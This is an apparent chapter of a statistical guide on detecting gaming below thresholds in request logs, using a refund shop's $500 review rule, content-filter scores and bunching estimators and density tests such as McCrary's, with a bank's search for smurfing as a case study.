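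Developers often ask a language model to rate something from 0 to 100, but models use few of those values, so their scores are already grouped when they reach the log. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models how confident they were in their answers. Each model used 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78 to 92 per cent of its responses. The models still favoured round numbers on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that one model gave eight different values across a whole dataset, and that more than half of its responses were exactly 95 per cent.

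Both papers studied confidence, but harm scores that a filter requested from a model would probably also cluster on a few values. If the filter blocked messages at 80 and the model often gave 75, many honest messages would score just below the threshold. Where the developer can see the probability that the model assigned to each digit, Merdjanovska and colleagues' method uses these probabilities to compute an average score. It produced at least 630 different values on every dataset they tried, compared with at most 12 without it.

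*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) advises first counting the observations, the distinct values of the score and the observations at each value. Its example, a dataset on academic probation, has 40,582 observations but only 429 distinct values. The ordinary density test assumes a continuous score, so it is unsuitable if there are only a few distinct values near the threshold. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) cites a version for discrete scores that Frandsen developed in 2017.

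### Prices that end in .99

Many claims for $499.99 are honest because many things cost $499.99. *Retail Pricing Format and Rigidity of Regular Prices* (2023) found that more than 90 per cent of prices ended in 9 at two of the store types it studied, and that 99 was the most common ending. The shop therefore has to estimate how many honest claims would fall just below $500.

Its raw log has 1,470 claims from $475 up to, but not including, $500. The bin just under $300 holds 150 more claims than the average of its neighbours, and so does the bin just under $400. The agent treats claims on either side of $300 and $400 identically, so the shop puts these extra claims down to price endings. It subtracts 150 from every bin just under a round hundred, which leaves 1,320 claims between $475 and $500. (The operator can use $300 and $400 again later as placebo thresholds, to check what caused the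 cluster.)

The subtraction assumes that price endings add as many claims just below $500 as they do just below $300 and $400. The corrected count should be 1,370 if the true number at $500 is 100, and 1,270 if it is 200. Any error in that number changes the estimate of gaming by the same amount. *Zero-Ending Prices, Cognitive Convenience, and Price Rigidity* (2022) reports that sellers favour 9-endings for cheap goods and rounder prices for expensive ones, so 150 could be too many at $500. A popular $499 phone would raise the true number.

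The extra claims might instead be a fixed share of all claims in the area, and so would fall in number as large claims became rarer. Lu and colleagues' method allows for either version. The shop found the same 150 at both $300 and $400, which is mildly reassuring, although two bins are little evidence.

The assumption fails more badly if $400 used to be the limit, because some customers may still aim below it. The shop would then mistake their gaming for the effect of price endings and subtract too much at $500.

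Economists usually make this correction with a regression that fits a smooth curve to the counts and includes a separate term for each round number, as *Coarse Wage-Setting and Behavioral Firms* (2022) describes. Lu and colleagues point out that this works only if the threshold resembles other round numbers. If $500 draws more requests than other round numbers for reasons unrelated to the threshold, perhaps because of that phone, the analyst can't estimate the excess from the counts at $300 and $400. The analyst then needs a comparable group that faces the same prices without the threshold.

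The shop can also record the order's price beside the amount claimed. The price explains a $499.99 claim on a $499.99 order, but the same claim on a $530 order might be shading. This would not expose customers who invent a claim on an order priced just below the threshold.

Comparing the number of requests for $499.99 with the number for amounts a few cents away gives a misleading answer. *Left-Digit Bias* (2026), a study of how people respond to prices and taxes, measures the excess at a price against other prices within 25 cents, excluding whole dollars. Almost nothing in a shop costs $499.87, so this comparison would find a very large excess at $499.99 whether or not anyone was gaming the rule.

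### When the classifier changes

An update to a filter's model can create or remove a cluster of scores just below the threshold, even if users don't change what they write. Suppose the filter blocks requests that score 0.80 or higher, and many harmless crime stories score 0.82. If a new version scores everything 0.04 lower, the same stories score 0.78 and appear in the histogram as a cluster just below the threshold. A later update could shift the scores again and remove the cluster.

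Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured such changes by having old and new versions of three models score identical research proposals. Qwen's scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation. The new version of Mistral gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different justification for each. A threshold just above that score would have had a large cluster beneath it. The update also replaced 59 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent, so no formula could have converted the old scores into the new ones.

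The same threshold can also produce different error rates in different models. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, compared small models that decide when an assistant should interrupt a conversation. One needed a threshold of 0.60 and another 0.24 to interrupt wrongly at about the same rate (3.5 and 3.6 per cent). An operator who changes models will therefore often change the threshold too, and should log the date of each change.

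The operator can check whether an update caused a cluster by scoring old messages with the new version. If the cluster appears among messages from before the update, the model produced it. Zhang and Yang propose testing each new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before deploying it.

Rescoring requires the text of the messages, but *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) recommends protecting privacy by storing only identifiers and hashes (short codes computed from the text). A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of a small random sample for a limited time. Without any text, the operator can still analyse the scores from each version separately.

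Preparing the log requires knowing when the scoring model's version changed. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI said that scores would be significantly more consistent across future models, but its warning about recalibration still applies. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored earlier results with a later snapshot of Perspective, an outside service that rates how toxic a text is. The results changed greatly for some models, and the paper found no announcement that explained why. An operator who depends on such a service can send it the same few hundred messages every week and record the date whenever their scores change.

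## Estimating how many requests have moved below the threshold

After the correction for price endings, the shop's log contains 1,320 claims between $475 and $500. To learn how many of them the $500 rule put there, the shop has to estimate how many it would have received without the rule. Economists developed a method for this, the bunching estimator, using tax records. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked for clusters of American taxpayers at kinks, the incomes where the tax rate changes. He found a clear cluster at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners, but only among the self-employed. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *Adjustment Costs and Labor Supply Elasticities*, studied Danish taxpayers and introduced the procedure that most later work has copied, which predicts the number of people near a threshold from the numbers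 further away. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, adapted it to notches, which are thresholds with a shortage of people above them as well as an excess below. The refund rule is a notch, so the shop needs their version.

### The procedure

The shop sorts its claims into bins by amount and chooses a window around the threshold. The window should be wide enough to include both the original and the new amount of every claim the rule moved. The shop then fits a smooth curve to the bins outside the window and extends it across the window. The curve's values inside the window are the estimated counterfactual distribution.

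Kleven and Waseem do all this with one regression:

cⱼ = β₀ + β₁zⱼ + β₂zⱼ² + … + βₚzⱼᵖ + γⱼWⱼ + νⱼ

Here cⱼ is the number of claims in bin j, zⱼ is the amount at the middle of the bin, and p is the degree of the polynomial, which determines how much the curve can bend. Wⱼ equals 1 for bins inside the window and 0 for the rest, and νⱼ is the error. Each bin inside the window has its own γⱼ, which absorbs whatever count that bin happens to have, so only the bins outside the window influence the curve. The predicted count, ĉⱼ, is the polynomial part alone. The estimates are then

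B = sum of (cⱼ − ĉⱼ) over the window's bins below the threshold

M = sum of (ĉⱼ − cⱼ) over the window's bins above the threshold

b = B ÷ (predicted count per bin at the threshold)

B is the excess mass, M the missing mass and b the normalised excess. Normalising matters because 360 extra claims is a lot for a shop that expects 100 in each bin but very few for one that expects 10,000. Chetty and colleagues divide by the average predicted count across the whole window, which usually makes little difference. At the income where Denmark's top tax rate began, b was 0.81, so the extra taxpayers equalled 81 per cent of the number in a normal 1,000-kroner bin. The figure was 1.79 for married women, 0.25 for single men and 3.54 for teachers. A single estimate for a whole log could hide differences this large.

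*Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a World Bank guide for newcomers to the method, names two assumptions behind it. People must move in only one direction and stay within the window, and the counterfactual distribution must be smooth enough for a curve to describe it. The guide calls the first assumption often weaker than it sounds, because a rule usually gives people a reason to move one way only, and the second fairly strong.

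### The refund shop's numbers

The table shows the shop's corrected counts. Each bin includes its lower edge and excludes its upper one.

| Claim amount | Claims | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400–$425 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 0 |
| $425–$450 | 1,060 | 1,060 | 0 |
| $450–$475 | 1,100 | 1,040 | +60 |
| $475–$500 | 1,320 | 1,020 | +300 |
| $500–$525 | 760 | 1,000 | −240 |
| $525–$550 | 890 | 980 | −90 |
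| $550–$575 | 930 | 960 | −30 |
| $575–$600 | 940 | 940 | 0 |

The window runs from $450 to $575. The three bins outside it lie on a straight line that falls by 20 claims per bin. The excess mass is 60 + 300 = 360 claims, and the missing mass is 240 + 90 + 30 = 360. Shading would produce equal totals and a shortage that shrinks with distance from $500. The 60 extra claims between $450 and $475 could come from customers who left a margin below $500 or dropped an item from the form.

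The line passes through 1,010 at the threshold, midway between 1,020 and 1,000, so the normalised excess is 360 ÷ 1,010, or about 0.36 of a bin. With $25 bins, this is about $9. By Waseem's approximation, $9 is the average amount that customers near the threshold would give up to avoid review, counting those who have never heard of the rule as giving up nothing. The customers who moved gave up much more. If claims lie on average in the middle of their bins, the 360 claims would have totalled $188,250 without the rule and came to $174,000 with it, a reduction of about $40 each.

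Kleven and Waseem also use the missing mass to estimate how many people would respond if nothing held them back. They divide the excess by the share of people who left the range just above the notch, where nobody gains by staying. In the shop's first bin above $500, 760 of the expected 1,000 claims remain, so 24 per cent moved. Dividing the excess of 360 claims by 0.24 gives 1,500, a rough estimate of how many claims could be shaded if every customer learned the rule. It is probably too high, because some of the 760 may come from customers who know the rule but would rather face review than give up $20. A narrow bin just above $500, where customers give up almost no refund by shading, would give a better estimate.

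### Measuring the uncertainty

Chetty and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. To do the same, the shop takes the differences between the counts and the fitted curve outside the window, draws from them at random with replacement, and adds the draws to the fitted values to make an artificial set of counts. It estimates the excess again from these counts and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of these estimates is the standard error. For the Danish figure of 0.81, the standard error was 0.05.

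Chetty and colleagues had records for the entire Danish population, so they interpret this standard error as a measure of how badly the polynomial fits, not of sampling error. The World Bank's guide is more cautious and states that the bootstrap may partially account for a badly chosen curve. The bootstrap can't reveal an error inside the window, where there is nothing to compare the curve with.

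The shop's table shows how the bootstrap can fail completely. All three bins outside the window lie exactly on the line, so every difference is zero, every artificial set of counts is identical and the standard error is zero. However, a bin that receives 1,000 independent claims on average varies by about 32 from chance alone. The remedy is to use many more bins. The Danish study had 101, of which 15 were in the window, and fitted a seventh-degree polynomial to the other 86. (How much gaming can hide within chance variation depends mostly on the number of claims, which the next section takes up.)

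Repeated observations cause a different error. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) uses simulations based on household incomes to show that standard methods find bunching too often when a person's choices in one year depend on the year before. The same methods overestimated bunching among charities in real data. A business customer who returns a $480 printer every month could mislead the shop in the same way. Marx instead follows the same people over time.

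### How wide the window should be

The shop could reasonably have chosen another window. These are the results with a straight line fitted to whichever bins remain:

| Window | Excess mass | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| $450–$525 | 396 | 215 |
| $450–$550 | 371 | 311 |
| $450–$575 | 360 | 360 |
| $475–$575 | 286 | 397 |

If the window ends too early, the depleted bins left outside it pull the line down, which exaggerates the excess and understates the shortage. If the window starts too late, the bin from $450 to $475, which contains some of the extra claims, pulls the line up and has the opposite effect.

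In their 2012 paper, Kleven and Waseem chose both edges by judging whether the resulting curve looked credible, and then checked other choices. The later version in Waseem's thesis still sets the lower edge by eye, since taxpayers in Pakistan clustered sharply just below each notch. To find the upper edge, the analyst starts just above the threshold and moves the edge up in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the missing mass equals the excess mass. Applied to the shop's data, this rule moves the upper edge past $525 and $550 to $575.

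Both approaches assume that the rule had no effect outside the window, which can be badly wrong. Until 2009, Finnish firms with annual capital depreciation above €50,500 paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than smaller firms. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) estimates that the higher rate reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18 per cent, and that the shortage extended to firms with more than eight times the threshold level of depreciation. A firm that limits its growth one year starts the next year smaller, so the effect accumulates. An analyst who fitted a curve to the larger firms would take their reduced numbers as normal and miss most of the loss.

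Something similar could happen at an AI service that suspends accounts at 10,000 calls a month, if customers avoid growing past the limit. Refund claims don't grow out of earlier claims, but customers who split a $900 order into smaller claims also remove claims far above any window the shop is likely to choose. If splitting removed 5 per cent of the claims in every bin above $500, the curve would be about 5 per cent too low there, and the estimate of missing mass would leave those claims out.

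### How much the curve should bend

A low-degree polynomial may miss the shape of the true distribution, while a high-degree one may fit noise, so the usual check is to try several degrees. In the Danish data, the estimate at the start of the middle tax bracket was only 0.06 and shrank towards zero as the degree rose, whereas the estimate at the top bracket hardly changed. The cluster at the top bracket was therefore probably real, and the one at the middle bracket was probably mostly the result of a poor fit.

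Sometimes the estimate does depend on the polynomial's degree. Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, reanalysed American tax records for married couples. With the usual method, the estimated response to taxes fell from 0.44 to 0.30 as the degree rose from 7 to 10. This is partly because a higher tax rate also changes the incomes of people who stay above the kink, so the observed distribution there is not the counterfactual one. Song corrects for this before fitting the curve, and the estimates then barely change between degrees 5 and 11. The refund shop does not need the correction, because a customer who has accepted review has no reason to claim less.

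The shop has a more basic problem, because three bins are too few to determine the polynomial's degree. Fitting a parabola to them gives the same straight line, but many cubic curves also pass through all three exactly. One predicts 1,045, 1,032, 1,018, 1,000 and 975 claims for the five bins in the window, which makes the excess 343 and the missing mass 413. Another predicts 1,035, 1,008, 982, 960 and 945, which makes the excess 377 and the missing mass 307. Both curves fall smoothly from $400 to $600, and nothing in the table favours the straight line over either.

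More bins on each side would rule out many curves but would not shorten the gap the curve has to cross. According to the World Bank's guide, analysts often know something about the shape from elsewhere. For example, high incomes commonly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people falls in a regular pattern as income rises. If a shop has several years of claims from before the rule, they are better evidence of the shape than any general formula.

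### Counting invented claims

Suppose customers invented 80 claims between $475 and $500 in addition to the 360 shaded claims, so that this bin contains 1,400 claims instead of 1,320. With the original window and line, the excess is 440 and the missing mass is still 360. The difference of 80 is the number of invented claims.

An analyst who requires the excess and the missing mass to be equal loses this information. The simplest way to impose equality is to raise the predicted count in each of the five bins by 16. Both are then 408, and the shop would conclude that 408 customers lowered their claims and nobody invented one. Waseem's rule for the upper edge also hides the invented claims, though less predictably. Because the two totals differ at $575, the rule would keep moving the edge up until chance dips or a changed curve added another 80 missing claims.

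Chetty and colleagues also impose a version of this equality, by raising the part of the curve above the kink until the whole curve accounts for as many people as the data contain. An operator whose requesters can create entirely new requests should choose the window on another basis, such as how much a customer would plausibly give up to avoid review, and report the two totals separately.

Even so, the difference between them is a weak measure of how many claims were invented, because each total adds up the curve's errors over several bins and the difference combines the errors in both. With the original table, the straight line gives a difference of zero, while the two cubic curves above give −70 and +70. An operator who saw a difference of 80 could not be confident that anyone had invented a claim, because a modest bend in the counterfactual distribution would explain most of it.

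### Clusters that spread out

The method works best when the moved requests form a narrow cluster below the threshold, but scores seldom cluster that tightly. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score 0.8 or higher, and 600 writers each tone down a message that would have been blocked, so that the new scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8. With bins 0.05 wide, each of the six bins gains 100 messages. If each bin normally holds about 4,000, that is an increase of 2.5 per cent, which a slightly different fitted curve would hide.

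The window also has to be very wide, reaching from 0.5 to perhaps 0.95, and there may be few messages above that. The analyst would then be fitting the curve almost entirely to scores below 0.5 and extrapolating it across the window, rather than interpolating between data on both sides. Simulations by Anagol and colleagues suggest that when people can't adjust precisely, the conventional methods may underestimate how strongly they respond and overstate the precision of the estimate.

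Kubota and Sugasawa (2025), in *Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation*, propose a method that treats the spread as part of the model. They study card holders who earn a reward once their spending passes a threshold, so customers there push the number up instead of down. The method assumes that the requests near the threshold are a mixture of two groups:

p(y) = π × f(y) + (1 − π) × g(y)

Here g is the distribution of customers who ignore the threshold, f is the distribution of those who respond to it, and π is the share who respond. For g they use the Singh–Maddala distribution, a flexible three-parameter curve that fits income and spending data well. For f they use a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side and peak slightly away from the threshold. The method does not require an empty stretch on the other side of the threshold.

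Kubota and Sugasawa first estimate g from customers well away from the threshold, adjusting for the part of the distribution they have left out. They then hold g fixed and estimate π and f from the customers near the threshold. The method is Bayesian. It updates a prior distribution for each unknown with the data, which gives a range of plausible values for π as well as a best estimate. An extended version estimates many customer groups at once and uses information from the other groups to help estimate the small ones. In simulations with 100 groups of 50 to 300 customers, it gave stable estimates even for the small groups.

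For a filter, an operator would need a different g, since harm scores lie between 0 and 1 and do not resemble spending. The proof that the estimates approach the truth as data accumulate assumes that both distributions have the correct form. If ordinary scores departed from g near 0.8, the difference would look like gaming. Kubota and Sugasawa also fix g at its best estimate and do not carry its uncertainty into the second step, so the ranges they report are somewhat too narrow. Their simulations compared the method with regression discontinuity, which manipulation invalidates, so the method's success there does not show that it beats the polynomial.

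### The objection that the counterfactual is never observed

The polynomial and the mixture both rely on assumptions about the distribution inside the window that can't be tested with the same data. Refining either method doesn't solve this, because people who respond to the threshold leave no record of what they would have done otherwise. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) gives an example in which the polynomial fits the data outside the window perfectly and still produces the wrong counterfactual inside it.

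The objection is strongest for kinks. Suppose 300 extra accounts stop at exactly 10,000 calls on the AI service that doubles its price after that point. Users may have cut back by up to 300 calls, if there would otherwise have been one account at each number of calls just above the limit. Or they may have cut back by at most 100 calls, if there would have been three accounts at each number. Both cases put 300 extra accounts at the limit, and the accounts that could distinguish them have all moved. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues proved in 2021 that the size of the response cannot be identified here without strong assumptions about the missing part of the distribution, such as a particular formula for it. Goff observes that researchers often acknowledge this result but still adopt the strongest version of the assumption by using the polynomial.

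A notch provides more information. Bertanha and colleagues prove that the width of the empty stretch above a notch is enough to determine the response, whatever the shape of the counterfactual distribution. Their proof assumes that everyone responds and hits their target exactly. The shop still receives 760 claims between $500 and $525, so it has no empty stretch to measure. There is no agreed way to remove such imperfections from the data.

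An analyst can state a limit on how irregular the counterfactual distribution could be and report every estimate consistent with it. Bertanha and colleagues limit how steep the distribution can be. The same idea works for the shop's counts, where neighbouring bins outside the window differ by 20 claims. The count has to fall from 1,060 to 940 in six steps, so if neighbouring bins could never differ by more than 20, only a straight line would fit. With any lower limit, no distribution would fit. If the limit is 40, the excess could be anywhere from 220 to 420.

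If the shop also assumes that larger claims are never more common than smaller ones, the excess lies between 300 and 420 and the missing mass between 240 and 480. The low figure of 300 comes from a counterfactual that stays at 1,060 up to the threshold. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* similarly estimates the counterfactual density from an unaffected bin below the threshold instead of from a polynomial.

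The limit of 40 is a judgement because it cannot be estimated from the data. Bertanha and colleagues recommend first setting the limit to the steepest slope outside the window, then plotting the results for limits up to about twice that value. If the conclusion holds across that range, the choice of limit matters little. In their analysis of American tax records, the conclusion held for unmarried self-employed taxpayers but not for married ones.

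Goff replaces the limit on steepness with an assumption about shape. The logarithm of the share of people below any amount, and the logarithm of the share above it, must both bend only downwards. This allows many kinds of curve but excludes abrupt spikes and deep holes. An analyst can test the assumption on a reference distribution, such as incomes from before a tax threshold existed, and then apply it to the distribution being studied if the two are related closely enough where both are visible. A shop that ran its rule for a month without announcing it would have such a reference distribution.

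Goff examined 27 published bunching studies and found the assumption well supported in most of them. The exceptions were mainly studies of quantities other than money. An operator can therefore rely on the assumption more readily for refunds and purchases than for call counts or harm scores. Goff's approach also handles spread-out clusters, but the bounds widen because the unobserved region is larger.

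### The number who moved and the elasticity

Economists usually estimate the excess mass as a step towards an elasticity, the percentage by which people's income changes when the share of each extra dollar they keep after tax changes by 1 per cent. They want the elasticity because it might predict responses to tax rates that no government has tried, but estimating it is also the step that the assumptions distort most. For married self-employed Americans, Bertanha and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.55 with a model that uses information about each taxpayer, and 0.77 with Saez's approximation. Assuming only a conservative limit on steepness, they found that the elasticity was at least 0.48. By a standard formula, an elasticity of 0.48 implies that the best top tax rate is 48 per cent, and one of 0.77 implies 37 per cent.

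The shop only needs to know how many claims escaped review. It does not have to explain the 360 claims by customers' preferences, or assume that customers who value a quick refund at $20 this year would value it the same under another rule. The range of 300 to 420 means that between 12 and 17 per cent of the claims from $450 to $500 would otherwise have gone to the employee, which is probably precise enough for deciding whether to investigate further. Even some tax questions can be answered without an elasticity. The economist Moore shows that the distribution of incomes before a reform is enough to predict how moving a tax bracket's threshold would affect revenue.

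The same subtraction can show what kind of requests moved. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha used it to estimate the average offshore wealth of people who manipulated their reported wealth to avoid a tax, according to the World Bank's guide. Suppose the shop inspects returned goods after paying, and finds that 5 per cent of claims well away from $500 were for undamaged goods. Without the rule, it would have expected 2,060 claims between $450 and $500, about 103 of them for undamaged goods. If it finds 211 for undamaged goods in that range, the extra 108 belong to the 360 claims that moved, so about 30 per cent of those were false. If between 300 and 420 claims moved, the share is between 26 and 35 per cent.

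This calculation assumes that the claims that would have been just below the threshold anyway are false as often as claims elsewhere. It also works only for the group, not for any one customer.

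## How small an amount of gaming the data can reveal

The refund shop's log had 360 more claims just below $500 than the fitted line predicted. A smaller shop might find 20 more, which could easily be chance, because the number of claims in a bin varies from month to month even when customers' behavior doesn't change. The smallest amount of gaming an operator can distinguish from chance depends mainly on how many requests fall near the threshold, so the operator can work it out before looking for gaming.

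### Counting the requests on each side

The simplest test counts the requests in two bins of equal width, one on each side of the threshold. If nobody responds to the threshold and requests are equally common on both sides, each request is as likely to land in one bin as in the other. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* gives the example of 53 observations out of 100 on one side. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 62 per cent of the time, so the count is no evidence of gaming. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a review of the field's methods, recommends this binomial test as a check on more elaborate ones.

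In the shop's log, the corrected counts are 1,320 just below $500 and 760 just above it. The fitted line predicts 1,020 and 1,000, so about 1,050 of the 2,080 claims should be in the lower bin. The actual number is 270 higher, and chance typically moves such a count by about 23. An error of 50 claims in the correction for price endings would matter little for a gap this large.

To find the smallest amount of gaming the test can detect, suppose the operator expects N requests in each bin and m of them move from above the threshold to below it. The lower count rises by m, while its standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, is √(N/2). The operator suspects an excess on one side only, so a one-sided test is appropriate. At the 5 per cent level, meaning that it raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nobody games the rule, the excess must be more than 1.645 standard deviations.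 For the test to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the true number of moved requests must be another 0.842 standard deviations higher:

m = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(N/2)

| Requests expected on each side | Moved requests needed | Share of the requests above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 176 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 556 | 0.56% |

To detect a share of gamed requests half as large, the test needs four times as many requests. Invented claims are harder to detect because they leave no gap above the threshold. With 1,000 requests on each side of the threshold, there must be about 114 invented claims for the test to detect them.

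Bin width matters too. A shop that receives ten claims per dollar has 1,000 claims in a $100 bin and 250 in a $25 bin. Detecting gaming takes 56 moved claims in the wider bin but only 28 in the narrower one, so the narrower bin is more sensitive if customers understate only claims up to $520.

These figures assume that the operator knows how the requests would have split without gaming. An operator who assumed an even split when the true expectation was 1,020 and 1,000 would raise a false alarm more than 11 per cent of the time instead of 5. With a hundred times as many claims, the same mistake would cause a false alarm almost every time, because the apparent excess would be 1,000 claims and chance variation about 225. The operator can therefore use a larger log to detect smaller amounts of gaming only by also predicting the split more accurately. Narrower bins help, because the distribution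 expected without gaming changes less across them.

The formula also treats requests as independent. If 100 accounts on each side of the threshold send ten claims each, and each account always claims about the same amount, the 1,000 claims on each side contain roughly as much information as 100 independent claims. Gaming would then have to reach about 18 per cent before the test could reliably detect it.

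### Tests that do not assume the split

McCrary's density test estimates the split from the data. The operator makes a histogram with very narrow bins. Separately on each side, the operator fits a straight line to the heights of the nearby bins, giving the closest bins the most weight, and finds the height of each line at the threshold. The test compares the two heights:

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

standard error of θ = √[ (24/5) × (1/(nh)) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) ]

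Here f₊ and f₋ are the estimated densities just above and just below the threshold, and n is the total number of requests. The bandwidth, h, is the greatest distance from the threshold at which a bin still counts. If the bandwidth contains 1,000 requests on each side, the standard error is about 0.098. A one-sided test then has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a θ of about −0.24, which corresponds to moving about 12 per cent of the requests. The binomial test could detect a shift of 5.6 per cent, but it assumed that the split expected without gaming was already known.

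The choice of test can decide whether an operator finds anything. In the earlier content filter example, 600 writers toned down messages that would have scored 0.8 or more, and their new scores were spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8. If their original scores were spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.95, the bins just below and just above the threshold hold 4,100 and 3,800 messages instead of 4,000 each. A binomial test that correctly assumed an even split would detect the gaming about 96 per cent of the time. McCrary's test, with a bandwidth of 0.05, would detect it less than half the time.

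McCrary's test on votes in the US House of Representatives showed no jump at 50 per cent in candidates' vote shares, which nobody can set exactly, but strong evidence of one in roll-call votes, where members can trade support. The test works only if people move mostly in one direction. If teachers push some students' scores above a pass mark and an equal number below it, the jump disappears.

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity*, describe software for the newer test that does not bin the data first. The test uses the cumulative distribution, which is the share of requests at or below each amount. This curve climbs faster where requests are denser, so its slope at the threshold gives the density there. The software fits a low-degree polynomial to the curve on each side of the threshold and compares the slopes.

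A wide bandwidth includes more requests but lets the distribution's curvature distort the estimate. In simulations with 1,000 observations, a test that ignored the distortion raised false alarms more than 20 per cent of the time. The recommended version adjusts for it by using a polynomial one degree higher than the one it used to choose the bandwidth. This lowers false alarms to about 5 per cent but makes the test less sensitive. When the density just above the threshold was half the density just below, the recommended version detected the jump less than half the time. Among refund claims, a gap that large would mean that a third of the nearby claims had moved. An optional setting makes the test more sensitive by assuming that the distribution's height changes at the threshold but its slope does not. Shading violates that assumption, because the shortage of requests shrinks with distance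 from the threshold.

Both tests require the distribution to be smooth on each side. Firmin (2026), in *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings*, shows that they perform poorly near spikes and kinks, and proposes a test that requires only that the density settle to some value as scores approach the threshold from each side. The test measures the distance from the threshold needed to include a fixed number of requests on each side. Suppose the 30 filter scores closest to 0.8 from below reach down to 0.796, and the 30 closest from above reach up to 0.808. The lower group covers 0.004 of the total span of 0.012, or a third. If the densities were equal, this share would be near a half, and would fall between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95 per cent of samples, so a third is evidence of a jump in density at the threshold.

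An earlier test, from Bugni and Canay's *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018), has similarly weak requirements. It counts how many of the requests closest to the threshold lie on each side. Their simulations include distributions so steep at the threshold that the slope is difficult to tell from a jump. Firmin's test has the same difficulty, and in one especially hard case with no jump, its default setting raised a false alarm 62 per cent of the time.

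Raw refund claims are unsuitable for any of these density tests because many are for exactly $499.99. The 30 highest claims under $500 might all be for that amount, even if nobody had gamed the rule. The shop does better with a binomial test on counts corrected for price endings. A filter with finely graded scores can use the density tests.

### A bank's search for leaked thresholds

No published study appears to have applied these methods to the log of a deployed AI system. The closest is *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025), which used data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. The bank's software raises alerts on transactions above certain secret amounts. The study tested whether money launderers had learned those amounts and were "smurfing", or splitting large transactions to stay below them. A leak was plausible, since employees at other banks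 had helped criminals launder money.

Jensen and colleagues converted the amounts to logarithms and applied the polynomial method. They then combined the excess mass and the missing mass into one figure:

ζ = sum over the window's bins below the threshold of (nᵢ − n̂ᵢ) + sum over its bins above the threshold of (n̂ᵢ − nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the share of all transactions in bin i and n̂ᵢ is the share the polynomial predicts. Because the formula adds the two masses, a transaction that only moves from one side to the other counts twice. To measure the uncertainty, they drew 10,000 new samples from the data, recalculated ζ for each and took the 5th percentile as a lower limit. A lower limit above zero would indicate smurfing.

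The window covered one bin below the threshold and one to three above it. The bins were wide. In the simulated data, the bin below the threshold began at roughly half the threshold, so for the refund shop it would cover everything from about $250 to $500.

The simulations used smooth, artificial data resembling two of the bank's transaction types, with 50,000 transactions of type A and 250,000 of type B. Jensen and colleagues randomly picked some transactions above the threshold and replaced each with as many smaller ones below it as the amount allowed. When they did this to 0.5 per cent of all transactions, the method detected the smurfing in both samples with all three windows. At 0.1 per cent, it detected the smurfing only in the larger sample, with two of the three windows.

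They then applied the method to about the same numbers of real transactions from the bank in 2019. None of the five lower limits was above zero, so they reported no evidence of smurfing. The table compares their estimates of ζ with those from the simulation, as percentages of all transactions.

| Bins above the threshold | Type A, real | Type A, 0.5% smurfing simulated | Type B, real | Type B, 0.5% smurfing simulated |
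|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.97 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 1.25 |
| 2 | −3.22 | 1.05 | −0.27 | 1.50 |
| 3 | not used | not used | −0.46 | 1.88 |

The figure of −3.22 per cent is a reason to doubt the result for type A. If there were no smurfing and the curve fitted well, ζ would be close to zero. The lower limit was −3.61, so sampling noise is far too small to explain the gap from zero. Launderers have no reason to move transactions above an alert threshold, so the polynomial probably fitted badly.

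An error of that size could hide real smurfing. In the simulation, smurfing 0.5 per cent of type A transactions raised ζ by about 1.5 points, from −0.46 to 1.05. If the bank's estimate would have been −4.7 without smurfing, the same amount of smurfing would have raised it to the observed −3.22. At that rate, launderers would have had to split about another 1.2 per cent of all transactions before the lower limit rose above zero.

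The results for type B are more informative because the estimates lie within half a point of zero. The highest was 0.12, with a lower limit of −0.01, so it fell just short of indicating smurfing. Judging by the simulation, an estimate of 0.12 would correspond to smurfing in about 0.05 per cent of transactions, or 125 in the year, but the two wider windows gave negative estimates.

The simulations also make the method look more reliable than it is. Jensen and colleagues ran only one artificial dataset for each case, so a bank cannot learn from the results how often the method would succeed. The artificial data followed a smooth curve that a polynomial fits well. The researchers acknowledge that other data may be less regular and advise users to run simulations based on their own transactions.

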